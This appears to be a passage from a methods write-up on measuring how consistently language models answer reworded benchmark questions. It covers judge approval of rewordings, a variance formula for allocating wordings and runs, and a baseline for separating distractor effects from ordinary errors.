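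A bigger worry is whether the rewordings kept the original meaning. An automatic judge had to approve each rewording before a failure counted, and it approved 87% of those written for TruthfulQA. People who checked a sample approved 83%. Some approved rewordings therefore probably asked a different question, and a program trained to cause errors is likely to produce such rewordings often.

The best evidence on reading comprehension is older and comes from Lunardi and colleagues, who reworded six multiple-choice tests. Models were least consistent on RACE, which is made from school reading exams. They always took the most probable answer, so sampling can't explain why their answers changed. Consistency alone is a poor goal, because a model that always chose the first option would be perfectly consistent. Among the study's models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones also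 tended to be less accurate. Family pass^k avoids this problem by requiring answers to be correct as well as consistent.

### How to report the score

A worst-case score for a sampled model means little without the number of versions of each question and the number of runs per version. The two numbers aren't interchangeable. Suppose a test has Q questions, with m wordings of each and r runs per wording. In a simple model where the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average score is

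$$\frac{1}{Q}\left(\sigma_Q^2 + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{m\,r}\right)$$

where the three terms are the variation between questions, between wordings of a question and between runs of a wording. More runs reduce only the last term, whereas more wordings reduce the last two. For a fixed budget, it is therefore better to estimate average accuracy with many wordings and one run of each.

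Separating the effect of wording from chance requires at least two runs of each wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) combines the two effects in its main results, so it treats the share of the variation in scores that it reports for wording as an upper limit.

Some choices add error that repeating the test does not remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and the scoring method. It recommends showing how the result changes under different settings, unless the test already averages over them.

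The score also needs a baseline for errors the model makes without distractors. Raising single-run accuracy to the power of the number of runs is easy, but it treats every question as equally hard, and errors may cluster on certain questions, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did. A better baseline is to run the unaltered question as many times as there are altered versions and apply the same rule. Suppose a model has a standard accuracy of 96%. When run four times on the unaltered passage, it gets all four runs right for 88% of questions. When run once on each of four passages with different distractors, it gets all four right for 70%. The distractors then account for 18 points. Subtracting 70 from 96 would give 26 points, attributing to the distractors eight points that the model would have lost anyway.
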